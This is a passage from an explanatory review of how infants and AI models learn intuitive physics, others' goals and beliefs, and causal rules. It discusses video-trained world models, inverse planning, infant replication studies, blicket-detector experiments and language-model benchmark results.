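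- *Depth.* They do the same with two images taken at the same moment from slightly different positions, like the views from two eyes. Nearer points shift further between the images.
- *Objects.* They move a patch in eight directions in turn and use the motion procedure to find which other parts of the scene move with it.
- *Physical interactions.* They reveal where a hand has moved to, and the network predicts what happens to the objects around it.

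The table shows scores for the larger version of ZWM, trained either on the 868 hours of children's video or on about 7,000 hours of more varied video. It also shows scores for the best supervised system (one trained on labelled examples) and for V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's video.

| Task (score in percent) | ZWM, children's video | ZWM, varied video | Best supervised system | V-JEPA 2, children's video |
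|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following points between two frames | 65 | 74 | 63 | 22 |
| Judging which point is further away | 89 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Outlining objects | 50 | 61 | 62 | 37 |
| Predicting physical interactions | 95 | 100 | none available | 37 |

The score for outlining objects is the area the predicted and correct outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. On this score, ZWM had a small advantage over another network, DINOv3, which scored 48% after training on the same children's video.

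V-JEPA 2 scored up to 96% on the physical interactions when trained on its usual, far larger collection of video. The test covers only a fraction of a second and nothing stays hidden for long, which makes it more likely that memory contributed to the V-JEPA models' failures on IntPhys 2. The drop to 37% with children's video also shows that V-JEPA 2's learning method depends heavily on its data. ZWM's method doesn't seem to, since its results with one child's 132 hours of video held up even when it was trained on the videos only once and roughly in the order the child experienced the events.

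To find out what made the difference, the researchers changed one part of the training and kept the network and the videos the same. When they hid 90% of both frames instead of showing the first one in full, the smaller version of ZWM's accuracy on depth fell from 94% to 72%. Showing that an inductive bias saves data requires this kind of controlled comparison. The bias here is a way of learning that separates appearance from motion, and it contains no facts about physics.

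On the physical interactions, the smaller version had made 80% of its eventual improvement after the equivalent of about eight days of waking experience. But those frames came from all 34 children's recordings, so they were much more varied than what one child would see in eight days.

### What the physics test leaves out

The test has 100 pairs of images of a hand and one or two objects on a table, and each pair is tried with eight random selections of patches. It covers whether an object moves as a whole, whether a supported object falls or moves with its support, and whether a push passes from one object to another. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the first frame. This criterion is easy to meet, since a blurry or incomplete movement can pass. On a finer measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means predicting no change, ZWM scored 0.93 for objects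 moving as a whole but only 0.74 to 0.79 for support.

Aw and colleagues left out object permanence because they think tests of hidden objects mostly measure working memory, so a failure would be hard to interpret. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to isolate other physical knowledge, but keeping track of hidden objects is one of the abilities a theory of infant knowledge most needs to explain.

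ZWM also makes a single prediction, whereas Battaglia and colleagues' simulations produce a range of outcomes. When several outcomes are possible, ZWM averages them into a blur, so it couldn't represent a tower that might fall either left or right. It can't predict far enough ahead to show the tower landing, either. ZWM's developers are working on a version that uses more frames and predicts how likely different outcomes are.

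No children took these tests. The researchers assumed that people would find such everyday tasks easy, and used supervised systems as a stand-in for human performance. The only human score is 84.5% on judging depth. Those people saw a single image, while ZWM was given two. So the study shows that a network can learn a lot from a child's visual experience, but not that it learns as much from it as a child does.

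### Whether physical knowledge has to be built in

ZWM learned from children's video to predict that a pushed object can push another and that an object moves when its support does, without being given either rule. This is strong evidence that a learner can acquire such knowledge from a child's amount of visual experience without starting with it, at least for events shorter than half a second.

Besides the learning method, the researchers designed the procedures that turn predictions into judgements about depth and objects. They also held the corners of the image still, so that the network wouldn't treat a moving patch as a sign that the camera had moved. They suggest that evolution may have provided similar procedures as fixed circuits in the brain, a position they call "architectural nativism". It requires much less innate knowledge than Spelke's account, but the idea that babies have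 such circuits is still speculation.

The children's ages also make it harder to apply the result to infants. The recordings begin at about five months, and those from the single child begin at nine months, but infants of three months already seem to expect an unsupported object to fall. When recording began, the children probably had some of the knowledge that the model is meant to explain, and they were already choosing what to look at. A younger baby, who can't yet crawl or pick things up, sees different and probably less informative events.

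## Intuitive psychology: inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

Intuitive psychology, the second ability in Lake and colleagues' "start-up software", includes inferring what people want and believe from their behaviour. Physical knowledge helps an infant predict where a ball will roll, but not where a person will walk, because that depends on goals and beliefs the infant cannot see. Inferring them could save a lot of data, since a single action can show what someone wants and how much effort they think it is worth. Imitation and teaching also rely on inferring intentions.

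### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand actions by inverse planning, which means inferring goals, costs and beliefs by asking which of them would make the observed behaviour rational. The observer needs a model of how people plan, which predicts what someone with a given goal would do in a given place. Bayes' rule then turns the prediction around:

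P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) P(goal).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A goal is more likely if it would have led to these actions and if it was likely to begin with.

People also hesitate and take detours, so the model assumes a noisily rational actor, one who usually picks the best action but sometimes a worse one. Write U(a) for the utility of an action a, which is the reward it brings minus its cost. The probability of choosing it is

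P(a) ∝ e^(βU(a)).

If β is 0, the actor chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably the actor chooses the best option.

Suppose an agent climbs a wall to reach object A but refuses to climb the same wall to reach object B. The effort of climbing offsets 3 units of reward, while staying put takes no effort and brings no reward. A perfectly rational agent climbs only if the reward outweighs the effort, so A must be worth more than 3 units to it and B less. An observer can conclude that the agent prefers A without having seen it choose between the two.

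With a noisy agent, the conclusion is less certain but still strong. Suppose β is 2 and the observer initially thinks each object is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. An agent then climbs about 2% of the time for an object worth 1, half of the time for one worth 3, and about 98% of the time for one worth 5. After the two events, the probability that A is worth more than B rises from 40% to 89%, and the probability that B is worth more falls from 40% to 3%.

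The observer can use this knowledge in places it has never seen. If A and B are equally easy to reach, the agent will probably go to A. If only A is behind the wall, the observer can't predict the choice from the two events, because the agent might prefer a B that is easy to reach to an A that is hard to reach. Baker and colleagues point out that some earlier computer models needed a large set of recorded actions to estimate how people with each goal behave. A model that assumes rational planning can instead calculate this for a new situation, but the result depends on the assumption being right. If the agent refused the second wall only because it was tired from the first, the observer would draw a false conclusion.

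To test whether adults reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals. They paused the animation partway and asked people to rate how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to goal B. If the dot went around the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. The dot's latest steps fitted both goals equally well, but a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

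The best model, which allowed the dot to change its goal on the way, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. This is only weak evidence for the model, because a simple rule that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96, and the two make the same prediction on most paths. The mazes with a gap are better evidence, since there the simple rule gives A and B about equal ratings. The participants were adults, so neither result is about learning in childhood.

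### What infants infer about goals

In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. The toys then swapped places. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy. They apparently understood the reach as directed at the toy rather than the place.

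György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues found that infants between six and 12 months expect even simple shapes on a screen to act efficiently. If a shape has been jumping over a barrier to reach its goal, infants expect it to go straight there once the barrier is gone. According to Baker and colleagues' summary of this research, infants could also infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two. This is close to inverse planning, but it doesn't require infants to think about what the shape believes.

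*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested a case much like the one with the wall. An animated agent would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one character, and a medium barrier but not a tall one to reach the other. The agent reached both characters equally often and made the same noises for each, so infants couldn't learn its preference by counting visits. Both characters then stood on level ground at the same distance from the agent, and it went to one of them.

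Infants looked longer when an agent chose the character it had made less effort to reach. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps and with gaps in the floor, to check that infants weren't just responding to the distance, speed or height of the movement.

| What made the goal costly | Infants | Looking time, less valued choice (seconds) | Looking time, more valued choice (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
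| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28 | 22 |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 31 | 27 |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23 | 17 |

The three experiments are small and each provides only moderately strong evidence, but their results agree, and the combined data from all 80 infants provide much stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues also compared several computer models, and only the one with abstract costs and rewards could account for these results and earlier ones, including Woodward's.

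This is better evidence for efficient learning than most looking-time studies provide, because the infants used their general expectations about agents to learn something new about one agent in six short trials. The study can't show where those expectations came from. Although ten-month-olds can't jump over walls, they could have learned what to expect from months of lifting their own arms against gravity and watching other people move.

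### Helpers and hinderers

Inverse planning can also explain how people recognise that one agent is helping another. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models an observer who watches one character affect another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box, and infers which social goal best explains the first character's actions.

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants who had watched a puppet show preferred a character that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed the climber down. This suggested that babies recognise social goals and judge others by them.

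ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that repeats well-known infant experiments on a large scale, retested the finding in its ManyBabies 4 project. Frank, who founded the consortium, reports in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that 37 laboratories tested about 1,000 babies and found no preference for the helper. Hamlin was the senior author of the replication, so the result is hard to attribute to a hostile team.

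ManyBabies used videos, whereas the original experiment was a live puppet show. *Are babies moral blank slates*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, suggests that this may have changed how babies engaged with the characters. But Hamlin reported the effect with a video version in 2015, so the format can't fully explain the different results unless the 2015 result was also a fluke. Frank thinks the original finding may have been wrong, but warns against jumping to that conclusion.

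Newer evidence also supports Hamlin. In a 2025 experiment that she discussed in *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, five-day-old babies preferred to watch helping rather than hindering. However, the experiment measured how long the babies looked at events, which is different from choosing a character.

A correction by Lucca, Yuen and Wang to *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* has weakened one possible defence. The paper had originally reported that babies who watched until their interest dropped were more likely to choose the helper, which might have meant that the others hadn't taken in enough of the show. According to the correction, this effect applied to the comparison condition without a social interaction, not to babies in general.

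ManyBabies 4 makes it doubtful that babies under one reliably prefer helpers. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that they understand goals, because a baby could see that one character is helping another up a hill without preferring the helper.

### Beliefs, and the trouble with measuring them early

Beliefs are harder to infer than goals. Baker and colleagues' model assumes that the agent knows the layout of the maze, which leaves only its goal to work out. If the agent may be mistaken, the observer has to infer both from the same behaviour:

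P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) P(goal, belief).

A girl who opens an empty box may want an empty box, or she may want a toy that she thinks is inside. Her action fits both explanations, so an observer has to remember what the girl has seen. Psychologists test this ability with false-belief tasks, in which a person usually puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it while they are away. Children generally can't say correctly where the person will look for the object until about age four.

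In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used a nonverbal test that seemed to show that 15-month-olds understand that people can hold false beliefs. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the experiment, in which infants looked longer when an actor searched for a toy where it really was than when she searched where she had left it. The infants may have expected her to act on her false belief, but some researchers think they were relying on something simpler than a concept of belief.

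A second method, anticipatory looking, records where a child looks before another person acts. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that most 25-month-olds looked towards the place where someone with a false belief would reach. The result became a key piece of evidence, although *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* notes that it came from only 20 children, ten in each condition.

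Most later attempts to replicate the effect have failed. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports two experiments, one with two- to three-year-olds and one with 25-month-olds, and neither reproduced it. On one measure, the 25-month-olds looked significantly more towards the wrong door. The paper's discussion lists several other failed replications, including one with a large sample of children aged two to six.

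ManyBabies then tried an easier test. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues tested whether people look to different places depending on whether an agent knows where something is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. Baillargeon was a co-author, and the paper was still a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

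This study didn't test false beliefs, so it can't directly refute the earlier claims. But a child who can't tell knowledge from ignorance would be unlikely to understand false belief. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers couldn't make this distinction or just didn't show it in their gaze. A 2025 study of infants' pupils and gaze, *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, found no systematic anticipatory looking in nine-month-olds and attributed this to their age. Age explains the toddlers' results less well, because they did anticipate actions based on goals in pilot studies.

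A different method gives some support for early understanding of false beliefs. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers judged characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location kept a well-meaning character from achieving a good result. The method relies on children preferring well-meaning characters, a kind of preference that ManyBabies 4 failed to find, though it tested younger children.

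The evidence is therefore much stronger for goals than for beliefs. Children understand goals early enough for this to help them learn their first words and how to use tools. A full understanding of belief may come too late to help, and toddlers who are learning words quickly may manage with a simpler sense of what someone wants and is looking at.

### AI models on tests of goals and beliefs

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, introduced in 2021, compared machines with infants using short animations of agents and objects. Eleven-month-olds recognised that an agent had a consistent goal, while the neural networks of the time mostly did not, even after training on many similar animations.

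Language models could also take the written tests that psychologists give to older children. Michal Kosinski argued in 2023 that GPT-3 models had passed false-belief tests. Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories made the models fail. In one story, he made a mislabelled container transparent, so the character could see what was inside, but the model still answered as if she had only read the label.

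In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) gave LaMDA, a Google language model, written versions of 12 developmental experiments. They changed names and objects so that it couldn't simply repeat published answers, ran each task ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5. LaMDA scored 3.7 on the best-known false-belief task but 2.5 on Ullman's altered versions. It did well at predicting efficient action (4.2) but badly on a task based on Woodward's research (2.0), so it had no consistent grasp of goals.

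LaMDA's only perfect score was for preferring helpers to hinderers. Kosoy and colleagues counted this as a childlike answer, but a year later ManyBabies 4 found no such preference in babies. People often write that helping is good, so a language model can learn to say so without learning it the way a child does.

Scores on the standard tests soon rose. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well as people or better on false-belief stories, but worse than people at recognising when someone had unintentionally said something tactless. Familiarity with the stories may have helped, as with other classic tasks.

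On Li and colleagues' picture and video questions, o1 did slightly better than people at understanding what others want, but much worse at judging what others can see. People's beliefs depend largely on what they have seen, so a model that misjudges this will also make mistakes about their beliefs whenever it has to interpret a scene visually.

Such models have intuitive psychology in a less reliable form. They are strong where the text states what people know and want, and weaker where they have to work this out from a scene. These scores come from models released by 2025, and later ones may be more reliable. But even a model that passed every test would have learned from an immense amount of writing in which people explain one another's motives, whereas the infants in Liu and colleagues' study worked out an agent's preference before they could read or hold a conversation.

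## Causal learning from a few observations in children and neural networks

A child who sees someone press a button to start a toy may understand what the person wanted without knowing how the toy works. To find out, the child has to learn which event made it start. Lake and colleagues think people do this by building causal models.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model specifies what affects what, and how several causes combine. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and makes a storm more likely, but the needle has no effect on the weather. Suppose pressure falls on 20% of days, and the needle drops on exactly those days. Suppose also that a storm follows on 70% of the days when pressure falls and on 10% of the others. Someone who sees the needle drop should put the chance of a storm at 70%.

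Someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the pressure, so for them the chance is the average over all days:

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention, an action that sets something directly. A learner who knew only that low needles and storms go together would predict 70% in both cases. A learner with the right causal model can predict the result of an untried action, and so doesn't need to try it. Interventions also help people find the right model. If pushing the needle down never brings more storms, the needle isn't a cause of them.

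In 2000 Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so children have to work out which objects are blickets from what the machine does. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites studies with such machines in which children as young as 18 months drew correct causal conclusions.

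### Backwards blocking

Suppose that one object in three is a blicket and that any one blicket is enough to light the machine, which is called a disjunctive rule. An experimenter puts objects A and B on the machine together, it lights up, and the experimenter then tries A alone. The table shows how probable each explanation is at each stage.

| Which objects are blickets | Before any test | A and B together light the machine | Then A alone lights it | Or A alone fails |
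|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Only A | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only B | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability that B is a blicket** | **1/3** | **0.6** | **1/3** | **1** |

The joint test rules out the possibility that neither A nor B is a blicket, and raises the probability that B is one to 0.6. If A then lights the machine alone, A is enough to explain the joint test, and the probability for B falls back to 1/3. If A doesn't light it, B must be a blicket. In both cases the learner learns about B from a test that didn't include B. Psychologists call the drop from 0.6 to 1/3 backwards blocking, because the later test reverses the increase from the earlier one.

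A simple associative learner can't do this. The best-known model of such a learner, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, gives each object a strength V and updates it after every test:

change in V = r(λ − total V of the objects present).

Here λ is 1 if the machine lights up and 0 if it doesn't, and r is a learning rate. Only the strengths of objects on the machine change. If r is 0.3 and the strengths of A and B both start at 0, the joint test raises both to 0.3. A's strength then rises to 0.51 if A lights the machine by itself and falls to 0.21 if it fails to, but B's strength stays at 0.3 either way.

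In *Children's causal inferences from indirect evidence*, Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik (2004) showed both sequences to three- and four-year-olds. The children generally drew the right conclusion about B from the test of A, although the two age groups differed somewhat. This result rules out the simple associative model, but not later versions that also adjust the associative strength of absent objects.

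The Bayesian account also predicts that, once A has lit the machine alone, children should mostly stop believing that B is a blicket if blickets are rare, but keep believing it if they are common. This prediction is harder for such models to match. If a fraction p of objects are blickets, the probability that B is one is 1/(2 − p) after the joint test and p after A lights the machine alone. That is a fall from 0.55 to 0.17 when one object in six is a blicket, but only from 0.86 to 0.83 when five in six are. Sobel and his co-authors found that four-year-olds took account of how common blickets were and three-year-olds didn't. The evidence for Bayesian reasoning is therefore good in four-year-olds and weaker in three-year-olds, who have already learned many words and how to use many tools.

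### Overhypotheses

The calculation assumed the learner knew that the machine's rule was disjunctive. A child facing a new machine doesn't know this, but may have an overhypothesis, an abstract belief about what kind of rule to expect.

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could acquire such beliefs from experience. They used an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which someone draws marbles from a series of bags. If every bag so far has held marbles of only one colour, a single marble from a new bag is enough to predict the rest. If the earlier bags were mixed, it says little. Suppose that black and white marbles are equally common overall, and let α measure how mixed the bags tend to be. In the model, the chance that a second marble matches the first is

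(α/2 + 1) / (α + 1).

This is 95% if α is 0.1 and 55% if α is 10. The learner estimates α from the earlier bags while also learning what each one contains. It can then learn as much from one observation in a new bag as it otherwise would from many, because it has already learned from the other bags what bags are generally like.

The same reasoning applies to a blicket detector. Three objects can go on the machine in seven combinations. A learner with no idea how the combinations are related would have to test all seven, or 15 arrangements if the order of the objects might matter. Kosoy and colleagues consider only 11 rules, of which seven are disjunctive and four are conjunctive, meaning that they require blickets to be on the machine together. With these 11 rules, the best strategy finds the right one in 3.55 tests on average. Knowing in advance whether the rule is disjunctive or conjunctive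 would save only about one more test. Most of the saving comes from assuming that stranger rules don't apply, which people may do without noticing.

### Preschoolers and adults with an unusual rule

*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) tested how readily people change their overhypothesis. Some participants first saw evidence that the machine was conjunctive, in that no object lit it alone but one particular pair did. They then saw new objects on the same machine. Object D alone failed to light it several times, E alone also failed, and D and F together lit it. The researchers asked which new objects were blickets.

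The tests of the new objects hardly favour either kind of rule. If one object in three is a blicket, the disjunctive explanation is true only if F is a blicket and D and E are not, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. The conjunctive explanation is true only if D and F are both blickets, whatever E is, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 3/27. Whether someone calls D a blicket therefore depends almost entirely on the rule they already expect. A learner who thinks both kinds equally likely should give D a 43% chance of being a blicket. This rises to 87% for someone who is 90% sure the machine is conjunctive, and falls to 8% for someone who is 90% sure it is disjunctive.

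Preschoolers who had seen the conjunctive evidence generally accepted that D was a blicket. Adults were much less willing to accept this, and later research found the same difference across several cultures and income levels. If the machine never misfires, the adults were wrong, because under a disjunctive rule, two objects that don't activate the machine individually can't activate it together. The adults may have thought the machine was unreliable, or they may not have expected what they learned about the first objects to apply to the new ones.

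Adults have reason to expect disjunctive rules, since one switch is usually enough to turn on a light. This expectation saves them time with most devices, but they need extra observations to learn an unusual one. Children, who have less experience, would have less to unlearn. The way the experiment presents evidence may also explain part of the difference between children and adults, because adults do considerably better with conjunctive rules when they choose the tests themselves, as the next section describes.

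### What children do when they can experiment

In Lucas and colleagues' experiment, the researchers chose every test, whereas Kosoy and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five experiment for themselves with a virtual detector and three objects. Every child first watched videos of two other machines. About half saw videos showing that one machine was disjunctive and the other conjunctive. The rest saw evidence that fitted many kinds of rule. The researchers then asked all the children to find out how a third machine worked and make it go.

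On average, children in every group lit the machine within 25 seconds, then kept experimenting for at least two more minutes. They spent as long on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones and ran about 12 tests with each.

Seeing the two kinds of rule beforehand made the children's tests more useful. Among children who had seen them, 71% ran a set of tests that could identify the right rule, compared with 32% of the others. This is direct evidence on whether an overhypothesis helps, because the experiment is one of the few that give it to some children and withhold it from others. But the children who had seen both rules also ran more tests (14, compared with about 11), and they were clearly better at identifying the blickets only when the machine was disjunctive. The experiment shows that an overhypothesis can lead children to collect better evidence, but it doesn't show that they need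 less evidence.

The children's strategy was also far from the most efficient. About two thirds of them tried the same objects in different orders, and almost a fifth tested the machine with nothing on it. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children were considering many more possibilities than the researchers had in mind, such as a machine that works only some of the time. Considering these possibilities is inefficient in a game with only two kinds of rule, but sensible for a child who can't know that.

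### Early AI systems on the same task

Kosoy and colleagues built the virtual detector so that AI systems could use it too. They pointed out that a reinforcement learner rewarded for lighting up the detector would have no reason to find out which objects were blickets, because it could put all three on the detector every time.

*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) reports tests of AI systems on the task, including written versions for language models. According to the summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learners could learn the causal structures that appeared in their training but couldn't handle new ones, and the language models GPT-3 and PaLM couldn't work out the causal structure from the observations.

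Google's LaMDA model, discussed in the previous section, did no better in 2023. It scored about 1 out of 5 on the original blicket task and between 0.4 and 1.1 on versions of the test from Lucas and colleagues. Kosoy and colleagues thought such failures might mean that a system can't learn to discover new causes from language alone and has to explore the real world.

These results describe systems from 2023 or earlier, and later language models do far better at the same kind of task.

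### The disjunctive bias of language models

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket test into a text game. A language model typed commands to put objects on the machine or take them off, then answered questions about which ones were blickets. Each game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets, and the model had up to 32 moves.

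The language models in the study, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models, did reasonably well with disjunctive rules but worse with conjunctive ones, and worse with eight objects than with four. GX-Chen and colleagues compared them with a program that calculated which move would rule out the most possibilities. This program solved every puzzle and took about as many moves with conjunctive rules as with disjunctive ones, so conjunctive puzzles weren't inherently much harder. Some language models explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

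Poor exploration explained only part of the models' errors. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the efficient program's observations, which left only one possible answer, the models improved, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to perfect with conjunctive rules. The researchers also gave the models a written version of the experiment by Lucas and colleagues. After conjunctive evidence, most models still tended to deny that the ambiguous object was a blicket, as adults did, whereas four-year-olds accepted that it was one.

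The researchers suggest that the models picked up this bias from text written by adults. The similarity fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since the study didn't vary the models' training text. The wording of the game might also have contributed, because "blickets make the machine turn on" seems to describe objects that can each turn it on alone. But the bias persisted under different instructions, including one version that defined a blicket mathematically.

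A change to the procedure almost removed the bias. The researchers had GPT-4o list many hypotheses, treated them all as equally likely, and asked the model to choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, it did as well with conjunctive rules as with disjunctive ones. Its weights hadn't changed, so it must already have been able to test conjunctive rules. But it didn't tend to consider them seriously from the start, and the more open set of hypotheses made up for this.

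### Rules that change midway

By 2026 the standard puzzles were too easy for some models. Alderete and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, in 1,085 attempts across several versions of the task. It solved the ordinary conjunctive and disjunctive puzzles every time. But the instructions named both kinds of rule, so the model didn't have to think of the conjunctive one itself.

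The harder versions changed the rule without warning. At first, objects A and B together lit the machine. After a set number of successes, that pair stopped working and C alone lit it. A model that answered immediately after the last of those successes was bound to be wrong, because it had no evidence of the change. Alderete and colleagues therefore also separately counted the attempts in which the model gathered evidence after the change. In the main runs with this easy new rule, Claude without any help was right in 79 of 81 such attempts.

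The researchers then made the new rule harder, so that C, D and E all had to be on the machine together. They compared Claude alone with two versions that had extra software around it. One gave Claude a plan that divided the task into stages, such as testing single objects, testing combinations and checking the answer. The other added monitors to the plan. A smaller model regularly checked for signs of anything unexpected and could notify Claude that the rule seemed to have changed.

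| Hard new rule, 50 attempts each | Claude alone | With a plan | With a plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Answered before any evidence of the change | 14% | 28% | 6% |
| Correct after evidence of the change | 73% | 94% | 95% |

The plan helped Claude find the right combination, while the monitors stopped it from answering too early. When Claude on its own got the answer wrong despite evidence that the rule had changed, it always named all five objects. It had detected that the old rule no longer worked but hadn't narrowed down the new one.

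The unaided model nearly always found the easy new rule once it had evidence of the change, so Alderete and colleagues' claim that current AI agents lack the capacity to revise their set of hypotheses is too strong. The developers also built into the monitors the idea that a rule might change. The improvement therefore shows that the right overhypothesis helps a language model, but not that the model can form one from experience. Each attempt started with an empty memory, so Claude had no chance to learn from earlier puzzles that rules sometimes change.

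All four researchers work at Amigo AI, a company that builds such agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that extra software helps. They refined the tests and the software together over many runs, and had already seen early results when they chose to separate out the attempts with evidence of the change. They do report where the software made no reliable difference. When the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, all three versions were correct in 73% to 77% of attempts. When the order of the objects mattered, the results depended heavily on the set-up, and in the largest comparison Claude on its own was right in 20% of attempts.

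### Whether models have just read about blickets

The blicket detector has been in the psychological literature since 2000, so language models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Those descriptions don't give the answer to a particular puzzle, because researchers vary which objects are blickets. But a model could have learned from them that such machines are usually either disjunctive or conjunctive, and that it makes sense to test single objects before pairs. It would then be using an overhypothesis from its training data, whereas a child has to form one.

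Familiarity is not enough, since the models that GX-Chen and colleagues tested had probably read the same literature and still struggled with conjunctive rules. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) renamed the objects "nexioms" in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* to reduce the influence of familiarity. Adults and six language models chose how to test four objects, two of which were nexioms. The table shows how often they identified both the right objects and the right rule.

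| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult with conjunctive rules, and its successful attempts took about as many tests (10.4, against 11.2 for adults). So at least one model from 2025 could learn a small causal system from as few observations as an adult. This makes it less likely that a system has to handle real objects to learn how to discover causes, though developers train reasoning models by trial and error on problems as well as on text. The comparison is limited because GPT-5's 24 attempts at each rule were four runs of each of six puzzles, and no children took this version of the test.

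The renamed machine still works exactly like a blicket detector, so a model could easily recognise it. GPT-5's result shows that success doesn't depend on the word "blicket", but not that the model would do as well with a system whose structure was new to it. Alderete and colleagues' versions with unreliable machines and ordered objects test this more directly, even though they keep the familiar name, and Claude did much worse on them than on the standard puzzles.

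Other researchers have kept the logic of causal problems but changed their content. One common test is "explaining away", in which learning that one cause was present makes another less likely, as in backwards blocking. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, found that GPT-4o and Claude explained away but GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro didn't. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 language models with people on 11 such tasks, including some with abstract content. A simple causal model fitted most of the language models' judgements well, and fitted better when they wrote out their reasoning. Adding irrelevant details made their reasoning more varied. These tasks state the causal structure in advance, so they test only whether a language model can use that structure, not discover it.

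Blicket detectors also leave out much of what makes real causes hard to find. In the standard blicket task, the learner can see every possible cause and control it directly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CausalGame* that tests of AI scientists have neglected three common problems: biased samples, measurement errors and hidden confounders. A hidden confounder is an unseen cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. For example, a drop in air pressure can lower a barometer's reading and bring a storm, so someone who saw only the barometer and the storm might think one caused the other.

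## Active exploration and the drives behind it

Someone who suspects that a barometer's needle causes storms can push it down and see whether a storm follows, but first has to think of doing so. Learners who choose their own tests can learn from much less data, provided they can tell which tests are useful and have some motive to run them.

### How much a test can tell a learner

Samiei and colleagues, who tested adults and language models on a renamed blicket detector, measured the value of a test by its information gain:

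information gain = log₂(N before / N after).

N is the number of hypotheses that fit the evidence. A test that rules out half of them yields one bit of information.

Suppose a learner knows that two of four objects, A, B, C and D, are blickets, and that the rule is either conjunctive or disjunctive. With six possible pairs and two possible rules, there are 12 hypotheses. The learner puts only A on the machine. The machine lights up only if the rule is disjunctive and A is a blicket, which is true in three of the 12 hypotheses.

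The machine therefore lights up under three of the 12 hypotheses. If it does, three remain and the learner gains log₂(12/3) = 2 bits. If it doesn't, nine remain and the gain is only log₂(12/9) = 0.415 bits. On average, the test yields

(3/12 × 2) + (9/12 × 0.415) = 0.81 bits.

Testing A and B together is better. The machine lights up under five of the disjunctive hypotheses (all except the one with C and D) and one of the conjunctive ones. Either result leaves six hypotheses, so the learner gains exactly 1 bit.

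| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses under which it lights up | Average information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 12 | 0.81 |
| Two | 6 of 12 | 1 |
| Three | 9 of 12 | 0.81 |
| All four | 12 of 12 | 0 |

A test with two possible results gives at most 1 bit of information on average. Finding the right one of the 12 hypotheses takes log₂(12) = 3.58 bits, so a learner who wants to be certain of finding it needs to allow for four tests. Four are always enough if the learner chooses the best tests.

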